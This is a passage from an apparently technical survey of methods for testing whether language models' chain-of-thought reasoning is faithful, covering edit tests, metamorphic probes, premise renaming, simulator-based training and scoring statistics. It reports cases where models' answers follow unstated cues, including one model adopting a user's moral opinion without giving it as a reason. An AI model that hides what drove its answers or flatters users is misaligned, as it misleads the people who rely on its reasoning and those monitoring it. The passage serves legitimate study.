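| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on examples | 59.0% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 36.3% | 8.1% |

o4-mini was almost perfect on the code tasks when the question revealed the hidden values. Most models without extended reasoning scored below 10% on the counterfactual questions with while loops but above 70% on the versions that revealed r. Fine-tuning on examples helped mainly with the kind of function in the training data, while the gains from reinforcement learning carried over better to other kinds. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

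Vashishtha and colleagues also had o4-mini rate the models' written reasoning. Larger Qwen models calculated more accurately but were no better at following the three stages. A common failure was to assume an arbitrary hidden value. The researchers also count trying every possible hidden value as a failure, though this is a valid form of abduction if the model checks each value against the observation.

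The difference also appeared in word problems. GPT-4o answered 93.1% of them correctly when the question revealed the hidden value and 68.6% when it did not. In one problem, catering trays cost $68 each before a 14% discount, plus an unknown service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the question is what 11 would cost. The discounted price of six trays is $350.88, which leaves $3 in fees, or $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays therefore cost $643.28 plus $5.50, or $648.78.

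But this problem can be solved without abduction. The fee is charged per tray, so the total is proportional to the number of trays, and $353.88 × 11 / 6 also gives $648.78. A model could find the answer this way and then write that the fee was $0.50. Vashishtha and colleagues measure how well models answer counterfactual questions, so this response would count as correct. They do not edit the model's written steps, so they cannot tell from the scores whether the model used the fee it wrote down.

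## Changing the question and checking whether the stated steps follow

An evaluator can also change the question instead of the trace, run the model again and compare its new answer with what the original steps imply for the new question. Like the input edit to the pens problem, this avoids introducing a contradiction, but the model normally writes new reasoning. If the original steps and the new answer are both correct, their agreement does not show that the model uses its steps.

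The comparison is more informative when the steps are wrong. The earlier function f adds 1 to x and doubles the result. If a model writes y = x + 2 and answers 10 for f(3), replaying its steps for f(5) gives 14, while the correct answer is 12. A model that answers 14 is still following its stated steps, including the mistake.

The evaluator can also ask for the new answer without any reasoning. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) does this by ending the prompt with the start of an answer and taking the option letter with the highest probability as the model's choice. The comparison is cleaner because only the question differs between the two runs, but it can't show what the steps contribute, since neither run has any. In an edit test, this method would work better as a control, to check whether the model can answer that question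 without its steps.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane change a fact in the question so that the model itself writes a different name at one step. They then copy the activations from that step (the numbers the network computes as it writes) into the run on the original question, and check whether that run ends in the altered answer. As a control, they copy the same activations to a random place outside the step.

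### Reading a trace as a program

Hegde changes questions in order to judge answers when no correct solution is available. In one GSM8K question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, answered $82 with this trace:

```
16 * 3 = 48
48 - 3 = 45
45 - 4 = 41
2 * 41 = 82
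```

All four equations are true. The mistake is in the plan, because there is no reason to multiply the eggs by the number eaten. Hegde's rule for matching numbers turns the trace into a program:

```
a = eggs * eaten
b = a - eaten
c = b - muffins
answer = price * c
```

The method then changes one number in the question, runs the program with the new number, and asks the model the changed question once. If the two answers agree, the result supports the trace. If they differ, it refutes the trace. Both of the changes below refute it:

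| Question | Program's answer | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $82 | $82 | $18 |
| Eggs cost $5 each | $205 | $450 | $45 |
| The ducks lay 32 eggs | $178 | $72 | $50 |

Hegde calls this a metamorphic probe, after a technique for testing software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester checks whether the outputs for related inputs relate to each other as expected.

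Hegde requires, among other conditions, that the changed number be load-bearing in what the model wrote, not in the correct solution. A trace that wrongly ignores a number can therefore go untested. Hegde reduces this problem by also accepting a number if a second attempt at the same question uses it.

Of the 937 questions that allowed a suitable change, 847 also had a first trace that the program could parse. The results were:

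| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace supported | 146 | 95 |
| Trace refuted | 122 | 484 |

Of the supported traces, 60.6% were correct, compared with 31.6% of all 847 traces. The probe refuted 83.6% of the wrong traces, but also 45.5% of the correct ones.

The probe was most useful for mistakes that leave no sign in the text. Hegde also built a detector that checks only the question and the trace for false equations, unused quantities and unexplained numbers. But 67.1% of the model's failures contained no false equation. When the model had carried out a wrong plan correctly, as in the egg example, the detector flagged 12% of the traces, compared with 18.3% of correct traces. The probe refuted 140 of 180 wrong-plan traces (78%).

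### Why a mismatch is weak evidence

Hegde warns that a mismatch does not by itself show that a trace is unfaithful, because the model may get the changed question wrong. LLaMA-2-7B-chat answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly. In the egg example, $450 and $72 match neither the program nor the correct answers, so they may be better evidence that the model is unreliable than that its trace is unfaithful.

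A separate check on 1,500 training traces indicates how often this happens. When the original answer was correct, the program also gave the correct answer to the changed question 77.9% of the time. The probe refuted 45.5% of correct traces on the test questions. If the same rate holds there, faulty programs can explain at most 22 of those 45.5 percentage points. In at least half of the refuted traces, then, the program was right and the model got the changed question wrong.

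The same check helps to interpret the 95 wrong traces that the probe supported. These were 16.4% of all wrong traces, but only 7.2% of wrong traces gave a program with the correct answer to the changed question. So in more than half of the 95 cases, the program and the model probably agreed on a wrong answer because the model repeated its mistake. Hegde counts all 95 as misses, which is right if the aim is to find wrong answers. But many of them are successes for a test of faithfulness, because the trace correctly described a faulty procedure that the model used again.

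Hegde expects fewer false refutations from a stronger model but did not measure this. If a model rarely gets such questions wrong, a mismatch would be stronger evidence that it did not use its stated steps, but a match would be weaker evidence that it did, because a correct program and a correct answer agree either way.

### Retrying the flagged answers

Hegde also tested whether detecting wrong answers helps to correct them. The text-only detector flagged 540 test questions, 473 with wrong answers and 67 with correct ones. The model answered each of these questions again, and its second answer replaced the first. This corrected 58 wrong answers but made 50 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only eight.

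Let N be the number of flagged answers and π the share of them that are wrong. R is the share of these wrong answers that a retry repairs, and D the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils. The change in the number of correct answers is

Δ = N(πR − (1 − π)D)

Retrying has a net benefit only if π is greater than D / (R + D). Here R is 12.3% and D is 74.6%, so more than 85.9% of the flagged answers must be wrong. Of the answers the detector flagged, 87.6% were wrong, just above the threshold. Of the answers the probe refuted, only 484 of 606, or 79.9%, were wrong. At the same rates, retrying all 606 would repair about 59 answers and spoil about 91, so Hegde does not use refutations to trigger a retry.

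Even a perfect detector that flagged 540 wrong answers would add only about 66 correct answers across the 1,319 questions. Most wrong traces have no sound beginning that a retry could keep, because they either go wrong in the first step or contain no false equation. The best policy Hegde tried, using the probe to choose between the first and second answers, raised accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, which was not statistically significant.

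### Renaming creatures in a logic problem

Arithmetic questions leave some doubt about which steps the correct solution needs. In ProntoQA, the evaluator has the full proof. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, describe how a program generates each problem:

1. It creates a chain of three to ten categories, such as cat, carnivore and mammal, and gives some of them a property.
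2. It places an individual in one category, for example with "Fae is a cat", and applies one rule at a time until the proof has the required length.
3. It turns the rules into sentences with a simple grammar and adds distracting sentences that block shortcuts.
4. It turns the proof into a sample chain of thought, with one sentence for each step.

In one problem, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, and no carnivore is herbivorous. The proof's first step is that Fae is a carnivore, and its second is that Fae is not herbivorous. Because the grammar is simple, a parser can turn a model's sentences back into logic and check which earlier statements each one follows from. It can also identify a skipped step or a valid step that leads away from the goal, such as "Fae is a mammal".

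A model could answer this example using facts about animals from its training data, so Saparov and He also generated problems about invented creatures. The GPT-3 models they tested took fewer wrong turns when the categories matched the real world, which suggests that the models relied partly on such facts.

Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, used 50 ProntoQA problems to test which premises each step of GPT-4o's reasoning depends on. The method replaces a creature's name with a new one, runs the model again and checks whether the conclusion of each step changes. In one problem, Rex is a bunpus and bunpuses are belnuses, so Rex is a belnus. There are three ways to rename a creature here:

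| Change | New premises | Conclusion that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Rename "belnus" everywhere | Rex is a bunpus; bunpuses are zqbelnuses | Rex is a zqbelnus |
| Rename "bunpus" everywhere | Rex is a zqbunpus; zqbunpuses are belnuses | Rex is a belnus |
| Rename "bunpus" only in the fact about Rex | Rex is a zqbunpus; bunpuses are belnuses | None |

Nakamura calls the first two consistent substitution and the last one local substitution. As a placebo, the method also rewords premises, for example from "All X are Y" to "Every X is a Y". A step counts as dependent on a premise if the step's conclusion changes after the renaming but not after the rewording.

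Nakamura compared the results with the known proofs. Precision is the share of detected dependencies that the proof contains, and recall is the share of the proof's dependencies that the method detects. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consistent substitution had a precision of 0.794 and a recall of 0.820, for an F1 of 0.806. A method based on self-consistency scored 0.343. It samples the model's reasoning five times and, if a step stays the same, counts every premise as a dependency of that step. It is a weak baseline because it never changes a premise and so can't identify which ones matter.

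Comparing the text before and after a substitution scored 0.787, within the 95% confidence interval for Nakamura's method (0.760 to 0.852). On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the text comparison scored slightly higher than Nakamura's method, at 0.874 against 0.872. Most of the advantage over self-consistency therefore seems to come from changing the premises, and little from parsing the steps into logic.

A high score is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears. If "belnus" becomes "zqbelnus" in every premise, any sensible statement about what Rex is must use the new name, so a model that guessed the conclusion and wrote steps to fit would use it too. Negating a rule would be a harder test. If the rule were changed to "bunpuses are not belnuses", a solver could confirm that the correct conclusion about Rex is now the opposite.

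### The 66% of problems with an "insensitive" step

GPT-4o solved all 50 problems. In 33 of them, or 66%, Nakamura found at least one step whose conclusion did not change when the method altered a premise that the step needs. Nakamura describes this pattern as "right answer, wrong reasoning". (The figure was 28% in an earlier version of the paper, before Nakamura corrected errors that included how steps were matched to the proof.)

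All 33 cases involve a premise that introduces the individual, such as "Rex is a bunpus". Renaming "bunpus" everywhere doesn't affect the correct conclusion that Rex is a belnus (second row of the table above). The renaming is therefore a placebo edit for this step, and the step passes if it doesn't change.

The 66% is therefore not evidence of wrong reasoning. Nakamura acknowledges that premises of this type are a blind spot of consistent substitution but still presents the result as a signal that other methods miss. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method gave the same verdict for 49 of 50 problems because the model states its steps so regularly. Nakamura also reports 30 cases in which a step cites a premise without responding to its change, and calls them misrepresentations. The example given has the same flaw, because the step cites the fact that Stella is a bonkus and the method renames "bonkus"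 everywhere.

The blind spot also explains why the method missed most of the dependencies it did. The method found all 150 dependencies that determine which creature or property appears in the conclusion. The 33 it missed were all premises that introduce an individual.

Local substitution can find these because it breaks the link between Rex and the rule. But every later step may then change too, so the method also detects indirect dependencies. Local substitution alone scored an F1 of 0.721. Nakamura combined the two methods and discounted a change if the previous step had already changed for the same premise, which raised the score to 0.819. The discounting works because each proof in the test is a single chain. Local substitution also leaves the model with a problem that has no proof, and the parser could read only 69.2% of the resulting outputs, compared with 92.9% after consistent substitution.

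### Changes that leave the conclusion the same

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) change the meaning of a premise but keep only changes that do not affect the answer. Suppose three books stand on a shelf, the red one is leftmost, and the blue one is to the right of the yellow one. If the last premise is edited to put the blue book to the left of the yellow one, the order changes, but the answer to "Which book is leftmost?" is still the red one.

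The method starts from formal translations of questions in FOLIO, LogicalDeduction and AR-LSAT. A program swaps an operator, such as "less than" for "greater than" or "or" for "and". A theorem prover or constraint solver then checks that the answer stays the same, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrites the original sentence to match the new formula. The program works through a question one sentence at a time, so the changes accumulate.

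Changing the questions hardly affected accuracy. Gemma3-27B got 81.2% of the FOLIO questions right before any change and 82.1% after one change and after two. Results on individual questions were much less stable. Thatikonda and colleagues measure this with the flip rate, the share of questions on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For Gemma3-27B on FOLIO, it was 16.2% after one change and 26.9% after two, but the flips in the two directions largely cancelled out. The accuracy figures also include questions that allowed no further change, for which the researchers reused the original result. The flip rates exclude these questions and are based on small samples. The percentages match 11 of 68 questions after one change and 7 of 26 after two.

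These results measure how robust the answer is, not whether the model uses its written steps. Because the correct answer stays the same, a model can pass by remembering it or taking a shortcut, without working through every premise. If the model's answer changes, something in the new wording or logic affected it, but the effect may not have gone through the written steps.

To test the steps, an evaluator would have to check that they change even when the answer does not. In the bookshelf example, the model should now write that the order is red, blue, yellow. Thatikonda and colleagues made a limited check of this type, using Gemini to rate whether the reasoning supported the final answer in a small sample of Qwen3-4B's responses to AR-LSAT questions. Gemini rated the answer as supported in 87.5% of cases before any changes and 62.5% after three changes.

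They also made single changes that alter the answer. This is closer to an edit test because the solver supplies a new implied answer. On FOLIO, Gemma3-27B's accuracy fell by 23.3 percentage points after these changes, but rose by 3.6 points after single changes that preserved the answer. The model gave the original answer to 27.5% of the altered questions.

FOLIO has only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), so a model that guessed at random would give the original answer about a third of the time. The researchers treat a rate above 10% as a sign that a model reverts to the original answer. The rates for the seven models ranged from 16% to 42%, and most of them could come from confusion rather than memory. An evaluator could more easily tell the two apart with questions that have many possible answers, such as arithmetic problems.

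### Which facts a step relied on

A step can follow from the question even if the model did not derive it from there. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) try to detect such steps in *NSF-CoT* by combining a logical check with an estimate of which facts the model used. They apply the method to questions that come with supporting facts or passages.

The method translates these facts and each reasoning step into simple logical statements. It then uses counterfactual attribution, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a step by considering what the model would do without it or with a different one. An SMT solver and a language model together check whether the step follows. Each step receives three scores:

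- Groundedness is whether the full set of facts supports the step. (This differs from grounding in the sense of tying a step to something executable.)
- Validity is whether the facts that the model relied on are enough to support it.
- Utility is whether the step helps to reach the final answer.

Suppose a model writes that Fae is a carnivore, and attribution indicates that it relied on "Cats are carnivores" but not on "Fae is a cat". The step is grounded because both facts are in the question. It is not valid in this sense, because the conclusion does not follow from the rule about cats alone. A solver that checked the step against the whole question would accept it.

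Pramanik and colleagues report that on OpenBookQA, QASC and HotpotQA, their method outperformed causal mediation, tests that perturb the text, and monitoring of the model's behaviour. The method's verdicts depend heavily on the attribution. If it misses a fact that the model used, a sound step will look unsupported, much as consistent substitution made sound steps about Rex look insensitive. The final faithfulness score combines all three scores, so an evaluator needs to see them separately to tell an unsupported step from a useless one.

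### A language model in place of the executor

Many questions have no program or formula from which to compute a new answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore use a second language model, the simulator, to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. The simulator reads the original question, the first model's reasoning and answer, and the changed question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is correct.

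To find out how much the reasoning helps, Hase and Potts repeat the prediction without it. Let g be the simulator, x the original question, r the reasoning, y the original answer, x′ the changed question and y′ the model's answer to it. The two conditions are

with reasoning: g(x, r, y, x′) = y′
without reasoning: g(x, y, x′) = y′

If only the first holds, the reasoning helped. If only the second holds, it was misleading.

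Some of their changes remove a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. In one example, a user has eaten a donut that her husband was saving for himself. She asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The model, gpt-oss-120b, also answers that it wasn't, but gives the opposite answer when she leaves out her opinion. Before training, its reasoning called the matter minor. Hase and Potts write that this reasoning did not mention her opinion, but the transcript they print mentions it briefly, without giving it as a reason. After training, the model wrote that it would adjust its response to fit her perspective. A simulator can infer from this that the answer would change without the cue.

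The training rewards reasoning that leads the simulator to correct predictions. When the reasoning fails, the model rewrites it, and the new version is used for training if the simulator then succeeds. With cues, the main score is the geometric mean of how often the simulator detects that a cue mattered and how often it correctly predicts that one did not. Training improved this score by about 35 points. For more general changes, such as asking about a different mixture or replacing "most" with "least", simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

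Even this small gain did not always come from the reasoning. On two of the four data sets, predictions improved, but the model's answers also became easier to predict without reading the reasoning. On the other two, the advantage from reading it grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. Training also raised the score only from 53% to 57% for cues that argue against an answer, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that argue for one.

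An executor's result depends only on the steps, whereas a simulator may also draw on its own knowledge or misread a clear explanation. For the general changes, Hase and Potts limit the simulator's use of its own knowledge by selecting questions on which it and the tested model disagree about the correct answer. The training also differs in what it changes. In the experiments with cues, predictions made without the reasoning stayed about as accurate as before, which Hase and Potts take to mean that training changed the text rather than the answers. The model became better at disclosing an influence, but this does not show that it now reaches its answers through the written steps.

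In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) take the gap between 35 and 2 points as evidence that tests with planted hints overstate how well such methods work in general. The two figures use different scores, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make this interpretation plausible.

Karvonen and colleagues look for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts and have an AI agent change the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read this function:

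```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Renaming doesn't change what the code returns, so an executor would predict no change. The original answers evidently depended on the parameter names as well as the arithmetic.

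The researchers ran most of their experiments without written reasoning. They also found many cases in reasoning models where the effect of a change was not easy to predict from the chain of thought. Running each prompt many times gives a rate of behaviour instead of a single answer, which would also help with chance mismatches in Hegde's test.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer model that learns to predict such rates after a change to the prompt. Its training data include 4,520 questions of this type, each with a target based on 10 responses. The target is 0% for 1,608 of them, so an observer that always predicted 0% would be exactly right on more than a third of the questions.

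## Scoring the answers and deciding which cases count

After an edit, a model can give the answer that the edit implies, repeat its original answer or give some other answer. In the pens problem, the original answer was $44, and changing the number of pens left from 66 to 78 implies $52. An evaluator should record these three outcomes separately. The compliance rate is the share of cases in which the model gives the implied answer. It can shift by several points depending on which cases the evaluator includes and how they treat responses with no readable answer.

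### Three outcomes instead of two

Suppose two models each face 100 edits:

| | Implied answer | Original answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Model B | 60 | 5 | 35 |

Models A and B both comply 60% of the time, but A's failures suggest bypass or a rejected edit, while B's suggest miscalculation. Merging the last two columns would hide this difference.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane distinguish the three outcomes and call an answer "disrupted" if it changes to something other than the predicted one. Somov and colleagues score every answer except the implied one as zero, which makes their experiment with a tool harder to interpret. Without the tool, many responses were consistent with the trace before the edit but not after it. When the model only had to pass its trace to a tool that computed the answer, this drop in consistency mostly shrank to less than 3 percentage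 points.

They explain the fall in two ways. For the results overall, they conclude that the models mostly had trouble with the computation. For the larger Qwen models on program traces, they conclude that the models had been bypassing the trace and working from the code, which the tool prevented. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on the same evidence, that the gap shrinks when a tool does the computation. The wrong answers from the runs without the tool would help to decide between them. Bypassing would be more likely if most of those answers repeated the original answer, and miscalculation would be more likely if they were scattered.

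### A baseline for guessing

When a task has only two possible answers, such as judging whether a claim about a table is true or false, and the edit reverses the verdict, any change of answer produces the implied answer. A model that the edit merely confused could guess and still give the implied answer half the time.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models endorse examples they wrote themselves, corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

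corrected rate = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

With two possible answers and a chance rate of 0.5, compliance of 75% becomes a corrected rate of 0.5. A model that never changes its answer has 0% compliance and a corrected rate of −1. A rate far below chance therefore shows that the model is not just guessing.

The correction changes one of the results from Somov and colleagues. On claims about tables, their twelve models complied with 48% of edits on average, which they describe as relatively high. The corrected rate is −0.04, about what guessing would achieve. Individual models ranged from 77% for the largest Qwen model (0.54 after correction) to 0% for a small Llama model. The Llama model scored zero on every measure for this task, so it probably failed to produce the required format.

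A chance rate of one half is wrong if one answer is much more common than the other. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares methods for detecting unfaithful chains of thought against annotators' labels. It reports kappa, which uses the same formula but bases the chance rate on how often each label occurs. On the AQuA algebra problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, a method that plants mistakes agreed with the labels 72.1% of the time and had a kappa of 0.30. A method that shuffles the answer options agreed 73.3% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.08 because chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement.

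Guessing matters less when the answer can be any number or name, but the chance rate may still be above zero. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane measured it by copying activations from an altered step to a random place. Qwen3-4B then gave the answer implied by the altered step 11.3% of the time, compared with 76.9% when they copied the activations into the matching step of another run.

### Keeping only the correct cases

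Researchers often exclude problems that the model got wrong before the edit. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane kept only runs with a correct answer in exactly the right format. This left 224 of 250 runs for Qwen3-4B but only 120 of 250 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, so their comparison of the two models used nearly all the problems for one and fewer than half for the other.

Pan and Pan worked out how much a filter on correct answers changes a compliance rate. Each of their arithmetic, logic-circuit and network tasks comes in three versions, which the model receives separately. A small arithmetic task in this style could look like this:

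| Version | Task | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | S1 = 4 + 5; S2 = S1 × 2; S3 = S2 − 3 | 15 |
| Edited | S1 = 4 + 5; S2 = 12 (given); S3 = S2 − 3 | 9 |
| Placebo | The factual task in a different form with the same meaning | 15 |

They use two variables for each task. C, which here does not stand for the executor, is 1 if the model gets the factual version right and 0 if it doesn't. A is 1 if the model gives the implied answer to the edited version and 0 if it doesn't. Writing E for the average over all tasks,

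compliance over all cases = E[A]

compliance among correct cases = E[AC] / E[C]

The product AC is 1 only when the model gets both versions right. The gap between the two rates is

E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive if the two successes occur together more often than they would if they were independent. In that case, the filter raises the score. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the model works.

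The largest experiment used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on 1,000 arithmetic tasks:

| | Complied with the edit | Did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer correct | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Factual answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

Accuracy was 0.515 and compliance over all cases was 0.507. If the two were unrelated, the model would succeed at both versions in 0.515 × 0.507 = 0.261 of cases. It did so in 0.299, so the covariance is about 0.038. Dividing this by the accuracy gives 0.074, which is the 7.4-percentage-point gap between compliance among the correct cases (299/515 = 0.581) and compliance over all cases.

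The gap also equals the share of wrong answers multiplied by the difference in compliance between correct and wrong cases. For GLM-5.3, this is 0.485 × (0.581 − 0.429), which again gives 0.074. The filter therefore matters less for models that rarely make mistakes. If GLM-5.3 had been 95% accurate with the same difference in compliance, the gap would have been 0.008.

Pan and Pan report four deployments with accuracy below 100%. They use the word "deployment" because a model with the same name behaved differently on two services.

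| Deployment | Tasks | Accuracy | Compliance, all cases | Compliance, correct cases | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

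All four gaps are positive, but the intervals for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro include zero. Pan and Pan combine the four using an odds ratio. For GLM-5.3, the odds of compliance are 299 to 216 when the factual answer is correct and 208 to 277 when it is wrong, a ratio of 1.84. The pooled ratio, which compares cases only within the same deployment, is 1.70. GLM-5.3 supplies most of the data. Without it, the published counts give a pooled ratio of about 1.47, which is still statistically significant (p = 0.025).

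### What the gap consists of

The identity applies to any test that filters on correct answers, but the 7.4 points may not hold for other tests. Because the edited version is a separate problem with one value filled in, compliance partly measures whether the model can solve that problem. A model that solves one problem will tend to solve a nearly identical one, which would produce a positive covariance even if reliance on written steps had no effect.

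The results for tasks of different sizes show that a model's ability affects its score. On the tasks with 11 editable operations, GLM-5.3 got 30% of the factual versions right but 55% of the edited ones, probably because being given a value left it less to calculate.

But lack of ability doesn't explain every failure to comply with an edit. Qwen3.8-Max answered all 20 of its factual tasks correctly but complied with only 12 of the edits. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite answered 17 out of 17 correctly and complied with 9 of the edits. The edited versions need no additional steps, and a fault in the scoring is unlikely because a symbolic solver that follows every edit scored 100%. The models may have recalculated the value marked as given, or the low compliance may be due to chance in such small samples.

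The placebo results could help here, but Pan and Pan use them to validate the set of tasks and do not report them for each model. They also publish only aggregate counts, not the raw responses, so nobody else can check how often GLM-5.3 repeated its original answer in the 493 cases where it failed to comply.

Some of the gap comes from difficulty. If harder tasks lower both accuracy and compliance, a filter on correct answers selects the easier tasks. Pan and Pan measured this by splitting the covariance according to D, the number of editable operations in a task:

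Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(A, C | D)]

The first term reflects differences between groups of tasks with different numbers of operations, and the second reflects the association among tasks with the same number of operations. For GLM-5.3, the differences between groups account for 3.1 of the 7.4 points, or 42.8% (95% interval 26.8% to 69.1%). The cause of the other 4.2 points is unknown. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share is 21.9%, but the interval is so wide (−39% to 112%) that the estimate is almost uninformative.

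The number of operations is also a poor measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3's compliance fell from 92% on tasks with one operation to 38% with three, then rose to 55% with eleven. When Pan and Pan grouped the same responses by how far the edit moves the answer, differences between groups explained only 26.6% of the gap.

Pan and Pan also consider that a model might take a shortcut, reaching a correct answer by copying a hint rather than through its steps. Keeping only correct answers retains both kinds of success and discards the cases where neither route worked, which changes the mix of responses. In the arithmetic tasks, they planted a hint, a possible answer that was right about 70% of the time. They detected no use of it in the main experiments, though their detector would miss a model that copied a correct hint without saying so. The simplest version of their shortcut theory predicts gaps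 of 12 to 56 points, far larger than the observed ones.

In simulations, the filter could reverse the ranking of two models. A simulated model that relied on its steps 45% of the time scored 50.4% after filtering, while another that relied on them 70% of the time scored 30.8%. The reversal depends on the extreme assumption that a model using its steps without a shortcut is right only 0.1% of the time. When Pan and Pan raised this to 10%, the ranking reversed in 3 of 39,999 simulated settings. There is no evidence that such a reversal has affected a real comparison.

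Statistical adjustment does not fully remove the filter's effect. Pan and Pan gave more weight to correct cases from the kinds of task that GLM-5.3 usually gets wrong. This lowered the filtered score from 58.1% to between 55.5% and 56.4%, depending on the method, which was still above the 50.7% rate over all cases. It is better to test every case, which is possible with an executor because it can compute the implied answer whether or not the model's original answer was correct.

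### Filters other than correctness

Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found several other rules for choosing cases. In its experiments with hints, Anthropic counts only pairs in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Martin Tutek and colleagues count only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. A model can most easily bypass its chain of thought on such questions, so this rule could make it look less faithful than it is in general. The 18 papers are not a random sample, so they do not show how common each rule is.

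Counting only the cases where the answer matched the trace before the edit can also change how models compare. Somov and colleagues count a case as a success only if the answer matches the trace both before and after the edit, and they divide by all cases. On the table claims, Llama-3.1 8B succeeded in 17% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 56%. If we divide instead by the cases that matched before the edit, both models score about 85%. This filtered rate measures how often a match survives the edit, while the rate over all cases also depends on how often the answer matched the trace to begin with.

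Somov and colleagues put mistakes into correct traces and corrected mistakes in wrong ones. Most models followed the first kind of edit more often. An evaluator who keeps only correct traces can test only that kind, and will probably get a higher compliance rate than one who keeps both correct and wrong traces.

### Responses with no readable answer

Sometimes a model runs out of space, ignores the required format or returns nothing. Pan and Pan count these responses as failures to comply. The scoring instructions in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) treat them as missing, even if the unfinished reasoning suggests a likely answer. The rates in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) also exclude responses that a program could not parse.

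GLM-5.3 gave no readable answer to 72 of the 1,000 edited tasks. The effect on its scores is:

| Treatment of the 72 responses | Compliance, all cases | Compliance, correct cases | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 |
| Leave out | 54.6% | 61.8% | 7.1 |

The gap barely changes, but both compliance rates rise by about four points. If the model had complied in all 72 cases, the rate over all cases would have been 57.9%. So the true rate is between 50.7% and 57.9%, and an evaluator can report this range without assuming anything about the missing answers.

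Counting missing answers as failures treats a formatting problem as if the model had ignored the edit. Excluding them removes some kinds of tasks more than others, because missing answers are not spread evenly. For GLM-5.3, 57% of missing answers came from tasks whose factual version the model got wrong, although such tasks made up only 48.5% of the total. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* also warns that scoring only eligible responses can remove the harder items. In Hegde's test, only 64% of the questions had both a suitable change and a trace that the program could parse.

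When most responses are unreadable, neither counting them as failures nor leaving them out gives a useful compliance rate. Pan and Pan ran 20 network tasks with GLM-5.3, and only 3 of the responses to the edited versions could be read. Counting the other 17 as failures would have capped compliance at 15%, and leaving them out would have based the rate on three answers, so they excluded the experiment. In their test of logical circuits, GLM-5.3 got 99.5% of the 200 factual versions right, which left almost no wrong answers for a filter to remove. The evidence for a gap therefore comes entirely from arithmetic.

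### Steps matched to the wrong line

Tests that score individual steps must also match the model's steps to those in the reference solution. The first version of Nakamura's audit, which renames creatures in the premises of ProntoQA problems, had two faults, and the audit's correction history shows how much this matching can matter.

One error was in the program that renamed the creatures. The program sometimes added its prefix several times, so a "fumpus" became a "zqfumpus" in one premise and a "zqzqzqfumpus" in another. The two names no longer matched, which broke the chain of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out the break, and the first version of the paper presented this as a distinctive reasoning strategy of the model.

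The other fault was that the program matched the model's steps to the proof's steps by number. If the proof's first step was "Rex is a belnus", but the model restated the premise that Rex is a bunpus before concluding that he is a belnus, the program compared the proof's first step with the restated premise, and every later comparison was also off by one. The corrected program matches steps by their conclusions.

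Nakamura fixed both faults and collected all the model's outputs again for the same 50 problems:

| Result for GPT-4o | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one "insensitive" step | 14 (28%) | 33 (66%) |
| Steps that cite a premise without responding to its change | 12 | 30 |
| F1 score for detecting dependencies | 0.783 | 0.806 |

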